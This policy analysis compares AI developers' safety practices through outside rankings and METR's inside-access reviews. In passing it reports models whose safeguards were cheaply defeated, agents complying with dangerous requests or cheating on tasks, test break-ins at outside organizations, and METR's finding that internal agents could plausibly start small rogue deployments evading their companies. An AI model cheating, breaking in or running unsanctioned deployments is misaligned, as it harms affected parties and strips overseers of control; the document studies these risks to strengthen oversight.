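A supervisor could test whether comparison improves banks' practices by examining every bank in the same way, then telling a randomly chosen half how their practices compared with those of the others. If that half improved faster, the comparison would probably be the reason. The Federal Reserve's recent decision to share comparisons with banks might have offered a rougher test, but it came with fewer reviews and looser rules on findings, so any change in the banks' behavior would be hard to interpret.

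The existing studies also share a possible source of bias, because most of the researchers worked for central banks or similar institutions. Some of their results were unflattering to supervisors, which is mildly reassuring. But the studies often relied on confidential records, so independent researchers would have trouble repeating the work.

There would be too few AI developers for these methods. If a supervisor randomly chose two of five companies to review, both would improve more than the other three one time in ten even if reviews had no effect. With six companies and three reviews, the chance would be one in twenty, so even the best possible result would only just meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The companies also hire each other's staff, so those without a review might improve too, which would hide the effect of the reviews.

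The lack of loss data is a bigger problem. Even for banks, failures were too rare for Hirtle and colleagues to study, so they used bad loans and unstable earnings instead. AI developers have no similar record of small losses that reliably predict large ones. The benefits of bank supervision also showed up mainly in bad years, so several quiet years at AI companies would be little evidence of whether reviews were working. Security is the most likely exception, because a supervisor can stage a break-in at each company and time how long staff take to notice.

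With so few companies, a supervisor might learn more by comparing practices than by comparing firms. For example, it could review security at every company this year and testing for dangerous abilities next year, while measuring both from the start. If security improved first everywhere and testing improved only after its own review, that would be decent evidence that the reviews caused the changes. Companies could distort the results by moving staff from testing to security when the security review began, but the supervisor would want to know about that anyway.

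## Comparing AI developers from outside the companies

Several groups already compare AI developers without any of a supervisor's powers. Some score what the companies publish and how they answer surveys, while others run the same tests on several companies' models. Both methods have found large differences, so they offer an early check on whether comparison exposes laggards and spreads good practice in this industry. But outsiders see little of how a company guards its models or what staff do with a model before its release, and a supervisor would want to know about both.

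### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known ranking. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai were the only companies to answer it.

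Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The Institute let them decide how much weight to give each indicator. It converted the grades to a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. The grading sheets set absolute standards, so in principle all the companies could earn an A or all could fail.

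| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in these scores mean very little. The scorecard seems to award a letter only when the score reaches that letter's full value, so OpenAI's 2.28 missed a C+ by 0.02 points, but elsewhere in the same document the Institute calls that score a C+. Whether OpenAI's grade fell in 2026 therefore depends on rounding. The Institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed, and therefore whether OpenAI is really ahead of Google DeepMind. The gap between Anthropic and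 Mistral, though, is surely too large to be noise.

A few of the indicators measure something other than safety practice. Companies get credit on one for answering the Institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be very careful with its models and still disagree with that statement. These are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they probably don't affect the overall grades much.

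Missing evidence is a bigger problem. On whistleblowing, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Chinese companies are particularly hard to grade from public evidence because the law requires them to file information about their algorithms with the government and assess security before release, and they make fewer voluntary public commitments than US companies. The Institute gives its experts a summary of the Chinese rules to reduce the resulting bias. Even so, a company that reports mainly to its government will give them less to evaluate than one that publishes long policy documents.

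### What twelve safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines a single kind of document in much more detail. The team at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company says how much risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score.

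A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a sketchy treatment, 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps, and 100% only for exemplary work. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies. They published their reasoning and the supporting passages for each of the 780 scores, so a company that thinks it deserved better can point to the exact line it disputes. Banks rarely get that much explanation of how a supervisor compared them with their peers.

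Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then worked out what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion. If s_ik is company i's score on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion, this "peer ceiling" is

C = Σ_k w_k · max_i s_ik.

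The result is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The number of frameworks a supervisor would judge to be lagging from these figures depends entirely on its choice of benchmark. If it treated the median as good enough, seven of the twelve would pass. If it used the best framework as the benchmark, only Anthropic's would pass, and OpenAI's would miss by one point. If it used the peer ceiling, all twelve would fail.

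The 54% figure is encouraging for people who want reviews to spread good practice, because a typical company could triple its score by adopting provisions that its competitors have already written. Companies would also have a weak excuse for claiming that no developer can commit to those provisions. But a company that adopted every one of its peers' best provisions would still be missing almost half of what Stelling and colleagues looked for.

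Comparing the companies only with one another would miss some of the gaps they share. No company scored more than 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. None scored as much as 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Stelling and colleagues noticed these gaps because they compared the companies against a list of practices from other industries.

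The gaps between the median and the ceiling may have different causes. Companies can borrow governance practices, such as an internal audit or a board risk committee, from banks and airlines, so weak governance may mostly reflect a choice not to adopt them. Analysing the risks of frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. If so, a horizontal review could substantially improve governance fairly quickly, but better risk analysis would have to wait for research.

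### How far to trust the 54%

The peer ceiling is a rough figure. The highest of twelve scores tends to be one where the scorers were generous. If all twelve companies deserved the same score on a criterion, and each recorded score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 16 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because on many criteria one company is clearly ahead and the zeros are hardly in doubt. Adding companies can also raise the ceiling but never lower it, so a figure for 20 companies wouldn't be comparable with this one.

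A more practical worry is that the best provisions might not work at other companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier. G42, an Emirati company, is the only one with a formal management committee for AI risk, and NVIDIA stands out for promising regular safety drills. Frontier developers may be able to learn from them, but it's easier for a company to promise a great deal when its models are unlikely to trigger the promises. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a framework will probably do well on criteria favored by people who helped draft it.

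Finally, a score of 100% is an aspiration. Nobody has shown that a company scoring 54% would have fewer accidents than one scoring 18%, or that 80% would be enough. The criteria are closer to an absolute standard than a ranking is, because a company's score doesn't depend on what other companies write. But they still measure what a framework contains, so a company could score well by defining a clear threshold that is far too high.

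### The range of practice without grades

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison covers the same twelve companies' policies and records which of nine common elements each one contains, without grading them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting a model from theft. Nine have capability thresholds, nine specify when to halt a release, and nine specify when or how often to test. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven specify that tests should draw out a model's full abilities.

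A count like this can make the companies look more alike than they are. METR credits all twelve with some commitment to accountability, yet Stelling and colleagues gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Both findings can be true because a policy can mention oversight without giving anyone the job of checking.

METR's catalogue is most useful for the passages it quotes side by side. Several companies set a threshold for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, but they measure that help differently. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. As capable models spread, the first two baselines stay the same, but a new model becomes less likely to cross Meta's threshold because other models could already provide the same help,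 so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. A letter grade would not show this difference, and a supervisor who wanted to write a common standard would first have to decide which comparison to use.

The catalogue also goes out of date quickly. METR described version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but two months later Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

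### Have rankings changed what companies do?

Of the eight companies graded in both the 2026 index and the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Supporters of a "race to the top" would hope for better results, but the lower grades are only weak evidence of decline because the assessment also changed. The new edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which probably lowered some grades. It also examined more closely whether outside evaluators were independent, and one expert on the panel was new. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer the survey, which left the experts with less to credit, although they also cited serious harms from its chatbot.

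Meta is the most plausible example of a company responding to being ranked. It moved from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework and running more evaluations. But Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and companies were preparing for new laws in the US and EU. The index may have contributed to Meta's changes, but we can't separate its influence from these other factors using the grades alone.

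The pause commitments are more informative because they concern a specific promise. In earlier frameworks, leading companies said in various ways that they would stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. These are the top four companies in the index. Lower-ranked companies had promised less and so had less to withdraw, which partly explains this pattern.

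Anthropic's case suggests that a company that retreats may lose little in a ranking. One of the experts said its change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic kept its C+, its first place and the best grade for its safety framework. Its rivals had retreated too, so its relative position was safe, as the theory of yardstick competition would predict. Because the index uses absolute grading, a shared decline should have shown in the grades, but it was apparent only in the experts' comments.

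There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors have weaker safeguards. Anthropic also explained its reasons publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favorably with the unexplained changes they found elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint pause by many companies. The Institute objects that these proposals don't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Until someone settles those questions, the proposals do little to bind any company.

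Other companies weakened their commitments while outsiders were already scoring them. SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might share fuller versions of its publications with outside testers. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework no longer named the internal councils that review safety decisions. An earlier threshold had also given a doubling of the pace of research as an example, and its replacement has no number. These revisions would be surprising if public scores put strong pressure on companies to make firmer promises, though Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for its changes, and its internal practice may not have changed.

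The law may even discourage precise promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A precise promise might earn a company a few points in a ranking, but it also gives a prosecutor something to enforce. Vague wording is safer for the company unless the law or a supervisor also sets minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

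### Running the same tests on different companies' models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results that August. This was unusual for competitors at the time. The comparison was limited, though, because each company chose its own questions and had reasons both to find faults in its rival and to stay on good terms with it.

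Independent groups have since run larger comparisons. In one, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that reliably got past each one. The estimates varied by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true cost of defeating their safeguards could be higher than estimated. The safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to defeat.

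FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, using only defences that at least some developers already have. The standard resembles the framework study's peer ceiling, but as a requirement. A company that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could make it a condition for buying a company's models. But such a standard would not cover an attack that no developer can stop, however dangerous it was. FAR.AI accepts this limit and calls the standard a floor, which a model can meet without being secure. For example, the estimated cost of breaking the two strongest models was above $14,000, which is much more than for Grok but not a large sum for an organized group.

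The results of common tests depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, compared 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena gave every model the same 735 dangerous requests five times each, in an environment cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for the most cautious model to 44.2% for the least. When Arena instead counted any compliance in the five tries as a failure, the average almost doubled to 28.8%. Two laboratories could therefore honestly report very different numbers for the same model.

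Results also depend on what the testers count. Arena found that in 29.5% of cases, a model took a first step before refusing. A tester who read only the final answer would have recorded these cases as refusals.

Whitehead (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that a new tracker showed large differences in how leading models behave as agents. The tracker is apparently Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

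The two Google models date from the same month, but their scores differ by more than ten percentage points. A single score for Google would depend on which model the testers picked or how they averaged the two, which makes it hard to judge a company by its models. The difference could reflect a deliberate choice, such as spending less on training a cheaper model, or a lapse that nobody caught. The test results don't show which, though someone who could question the staff might find out.

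Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in the models' training data, which is sensible but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan's *Latest News* says it helps secure models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has worked for some of the developers it now compares. Its results could be entirely accurate, but a supervisor who relied on them would still want a second group to repeat a few of the tests.

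Testers also disagree about how open-weight and proprietary models compare on safety. Whitehead reported that open-weight models did worst on the new tracker. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found that the two groups were generally similar, except on biological risks. Both could be right, because they tested different models with different questions. All the models in Arena's test were open-weight, yet the least cautious complied twelve times as often as the most cautious. Who built a model and how is therefore probably a better guide to its safety than whether it is open-weight.

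### Do the comparisons pick out the same companies?

Five companies appear in both the index and the framework study, and FAR.AI tested models from four of them.

| Company | Index score, 2026 | Framework score | FAR.AI's safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | No reliable way past found |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | No reliable way past found |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Defeated cheaply |
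| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Not tested |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Defeated most cheaply |

The index and the framework study rank the companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely only about 4% of the time, but these two aren't independent. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, and both methods reward companies for writing things down. FAR.AI's test doesn't share that weakness, and it also put xAI last. So outside comparison seems able to identify a company that lags behind, at least when the gap is large.

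Google DeepMind's case shows that a company can have a respectable safety process on paper and still fall behind on what the process is supposed to achieve. The company ranks third in the index, only a little behind OpenAI, and its C+ for assessing risks matches the grades of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its documents gave little indication that its model's safeguards were much weaker than theirs. In Gray Swan's later tests of safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon also did worse, failing in 5.7% and 6.2% of attempts, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

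The rankings disagree about Meta because they cover different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. Meta's is more explicit about how a model might cause harm, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can move several places when the topic changes slightly, so anyone using one of these rankings needs to know what it covers.

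### Practices that leave no public trace

The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence mostly from public sources and acknowledges the resulting gaps. It can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that official documents are truthful. It chose indicators partly because the available evidence showed meaningful differences between companies, which makes sense for a ranking. As a result, the index is least useful to a supervisor on security, where a supervisor's access would matter most.

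When a company scores badly, outsiders often can't tell whether it does little safety work or just publishes little about it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, only four of which have developers that publish a safety document specific to the agent. Some of the other 26 may have been tested carefully. The framework study has the same problem, because a company with strong internal controls and a short policy would score below one with weak controls and a long policy.

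Rankings can also expose the companies that disclose most to criticism. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing of its models related to their internal deployment. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before such use. This is good advice, but the other eight companies might need it just as much, and they avoided the criticism by not explaining their own practices. A company that notices this might disclose less in the next survey.

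Outsiders can detect only some broken promises. Anyone could see that xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results, released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. But outsiders would see no sign of it if a company ignored its promise to limit which employees can copy a model. Whistleblowing policies are also hard to check from outside. Meta's policy scores reasonably well, and the experts could mark the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other efforts to suppress dissent only because that conduct had become public.

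Testing models has a major advantage over reviewing company documents because it doesn't rely on the company's word. But outside testers generally work with released models that have the same safeguards ordinary users face. Company staff may use a newer model or a version without those safeguards. Outside tests can't show how many people have access to such a model, what it can do on the company's own systems, or whether anyone reads its logs.

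Outside comparisons also can't show how well a company tested its model. In the earlier example, one company spent two weeks on testing while its peers spent three to seven. An outsider would learn this only if the company published the dates, and even then wouldn't know whether the testers had asked for more time and been refused. A surveyor can ask, but four of the nine companies in the index didn't return the survey. A reviewer with inside access, as METR had when it reviewed four developers, can ask to see the testers' messages.

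## Reviewing several AI developers with inside access

In early 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, in the closest thing so far to a horizontal review of AI developers. METR is a nonprofit with no legal power over the companies, so they took part voluntarily.

METR had been planning something like this since the previous autumn. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), it wanted to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The goal was to find out whether the industry "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. METR could answer that question without disclosing which company worried it most. A bank supervisor running a horizontal review, by contrast, asks how the firms differ.

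### How the pilot worked

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models between 16 February and 16 March. This included access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and filled one of the biggest gaps in the public comparisons.

Each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its models were improving. METR combined this with its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, along with incidents of misbehavior that companies reported privately to METR.

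METR then wrote a private report for each participant, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote the public report, which came out in May. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments.

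A company could therefore limit the evidence METR published but could not change METR's verdict. METR usually had less independence than this. When it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, for example, Anthropic could review and edit METR's first draft (METR, 2026).

METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

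The pilot was also not tied to any model release. METR thinks periodic assessments of whole companies are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. That seems right for internal deployment, which often starts well before a release.

### What the companies could keep out

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its non-public information.

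A silent exit is a serious problem for a review meant to expose laggards, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave. If the lowest scorer drops out of the earlier hypothetical set of 60, 75, 75, 80 and 90, the average rises from 76 to 80 and the gap between best and worst halves, although no company has improved. Under these terms, readers of the public report also can't tell whether a company has left. For example, METR lists Amazon, as well as the four participants, among the companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments. That may well refer to other work, and it is not evidence that Amazon joined this pilot and left, but outsiders can't check.

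Companies could also redact or anonymize their non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. It says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, it knew of no redacted information that was important to those conclusions. This is more reassuring for readers assessing the industry as a whole than for those comparing companies. Suppose one company had nobody reading its alerts at weekends. If METR already believed that small rogue deployments were plausible, this fact might not change its conclusion, so its redaction could go unmentioned even though it could be the main finding of a horizontal review.

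Finally, METR tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but METR also says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the review's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist.

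METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models, so it depends on them less for money than for being invited back. The essay *total research transparency would be nice*, written just after its author ran a months-long process to inform the public about loss-of-control risk at AI companies, describes current norms as requiring evaluators to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. A company can wear down an evaluator this way without refusing anything outright.

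These concessions may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part. METR had no template to follow, and joining would have been riskier for a company that expected to come last in a published table. But by making them, METR gave up much of what would have made the exercise a horizontal review.

### How it differs from a bank review

| Part of the review | Federal Reserve | METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
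| Compulsion | Banks must cooperate and provide documents | Companies volunteered and could leave silently |
| Common scope | The same objectives at every bank, with some tailoring | The same kinds of access and information, and one question about risk |
| Comparison | Supervisors compare the banks before approving findings | METR avoided inviting comparisons |
| Private feedback | Each bank receives a supervisory letter | Each company received a private report |
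| Required correction | The bank must fix each finding | None |

The pilot included private feedback, and its scope was mostly the same across companies. It also resembled a common-team review because METR assessed all four companies itself.

The evidence wasn't equally deep at every company, though. Before METR published its findings on the four, one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed this separately from the pilot, and METR used the results in its report. Three weeks of testing will put more of a company's weaknesses on record than questions alone, so a reader who ranked the four from the report could easily be unfair to Anthropic.

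METR's *Updates* records that in October it published the results of a similar three-week test at a second company, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. This comes close to a horizontal review of one practice, but the two reports appeared seven months apart and the teams differed. If OpenAI's monitoring held up better, that might be because it was better engineered or because OpenAI had half a year to read about Anthropic's problems. If it held up worse, the testers might simply have become better at the job. Using the same people and the same staged incidents at both companies, within a few weeks, would have taken few extra resources and made the results much easier to compare.

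The pilot contained little comparison, but not for lack of evidence. METR's 2026 progress report describes the monitoring systems it studied as "of variable quality" but doesn't say how the companies compared. A bank supervisor with that finding would ask which bank had the weakest system and what the others did differently. METR was well placed to ask this too, but it probably couldn't have included much of the answer even in the private reports, because that would have revealed one company's confidential information to its competitors.

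The pilot didn't require anyone to correct anything either. METR could publish its general conclusions and hope that the companies acted on the private reports. Outside reviews may still have an effect without compulsion. After METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both the original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report (METR, 2026). That revision would correct a document, which is easier than correcting a practice.

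Anthropic's search of its own test transcripts is a stronger example. The search first found three break-ins at other organizations but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR hadn't found the incident or ordered the wider search, but having to give METR a complete set of records was apparently enough to reveal the gap.

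Anthropic checked its transcripts because it had agreed to share them, and a company that never agrees to share has less reason to count its own. A supervisor could deliberately give every developer this incentive to check by asking them all for the same records.

### METR's review of Anthropic alone

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. One part covered misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

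Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three arguments for a "low" rating: that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment if they occurred. A reader could accept the conclusion while trusting only one of these arguments.

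In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

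The reasons for the low risk rating matter more than the rating itself. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low for the next model, but if it is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm, that reassurance won't last as models improve. Limited capability was the main reason for reassurance, and a month later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

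Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, the internal version included examples withheld from the public that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic ranks first in the public index, yet an outsider relying on published documents would have rated its monitoring too highly.

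Formally, this review was less independent than the pilot because Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor points of wording and method. Yet the review criticized a named company more directly than the pilot's summary did. One likely reason is that METR didn't have to consider how the criticism would look beside its treatment of three competitors. Another is that the reviewers had a specific written argument to disagree with, whereas the pilot's reviewers had to build their own account of what the companies were doing.

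### What a second company's evidence would have added

Suppose METR had also read another developer's withheld examples. If that company's monitoring had caught the kinds of behavior that Anthropic's missed, METR could have asked how, and Anthropic would have had a specific method to copy. If both companies' monitoring had missed the same things, the problem would probably lie in methods the whole industry uses, and advising Anthropic to catch up with its peers would not help.

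To compare monitoring at the two companies, reviewers should stage the same incidents at both and count how many each system catches. A few examples from each company wouldn't settle which monitors better, partly because the companies choose which incidents to write down. A company with excellent monitoring may also have more embarrassing examples, since it notices more.

Reviewers would need to stage many incidents at each company to tell whether one company's system catches more than another's. Suppose two systems each catch three-quarters of staged incidents on average. In a test of ten incidents at each company, their totals would still differ by three or more about one time in five, so a result of nine against six would be fairly weak evidence that one system is better. With a hundred incidents at each company, a result of 90 against 60 would leave little doubt.

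Reviewing a second company would also help to interpret METR's main reason for reassurance, which is that Anthropic's models were too limited to cause a catastrophe in July. If that's right, less capable models elsewhere probably were too, however badly their developers monitored them. A company with weaker controls and models at least as capable as Anthropic's would be worrying. METR can't find such a company by reviewing Anthropic again, no matter how good its access is.

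Reviewing more companies would not have shown METR whether the risk was acceptable. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field still lacks a shared understanding of how large the risk of losing control is, what companies are doing about it, and how well their efforts work. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Comparing companies can help a lot in understanding what they are doing and somewhat in understanding how well it works, but reviewers need better science to estimate the size of the risk.

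Reviewing every company at once would also be fairer to Anthropic. Like OpenAI in the public index, Anthropic drew specific criticism partly because it had shared more than its competitors.

### More access, fewer companies

METR gained much deeper access to Anthropic in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Two of these assessments came out on 5 November.

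In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed there that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, and its agreement with Anthropic let it say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

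The new terms improve on the pilot, which allowed companies to hide redactions that METR considered less important. But they also show that deeper access may help the evaluator much more than the public. METR and Anthropic researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, and outside researchers can't help resolve that uncertainty if they can't see the evidence.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, and it applies even more to a horizontal review, which is partly meant to carry knowledge between competitors. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, but that these publications rarely contain enough detail to copy. People have tried to share evidence privately between companies and found it very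 difficult. A reviewer bound by confidentiality might manage better, because it could pass on how a company checks its agents' work without revealing what the agents were working on. The two will sometimes be hard to separate. METR found a few of Anthropic's redactions difficult even to describe without revealing the sensitive part.

Other developers may soon admit their own outside evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. If each company chooses different evaluators who ask different questions, nobody will be able to compare the results, even if each examination is very good. The evaluators could avoid this by agreeing on a core set of questions in advance and having at least one team visit every company.

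METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company process in late 2026. By early December, its home page and list of updates showed no second report and named no participants. This is weak evidence that the repeat isn't happening, because neither page lists the first report and the year isn't over. METR seems to have enough money, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, partly for risk assessments. But it needs several competing companies to agree again, and under the pilot's terms any of them could drop out without the public finding out.

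## Who could require a cross-firm review of AI developers

METR could review four companies together only because all four agreed. A public body running a horizontal review would need the power to put the same questions to every developer, check the answers independently, compare them, and require a company with weak safety practices to change them. It would also have to decide how much to publish. As of December 2026, the European Commission comes closest to having these powers, although the articles that grant its powers do not mention comparing companies.

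### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with further duties for providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a provider has to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. Under Article 101, a company that refuses or sends misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

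The power applies to one provider at a time, but the Commission can send similar questions to many, and it did so almost immediately. Its first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

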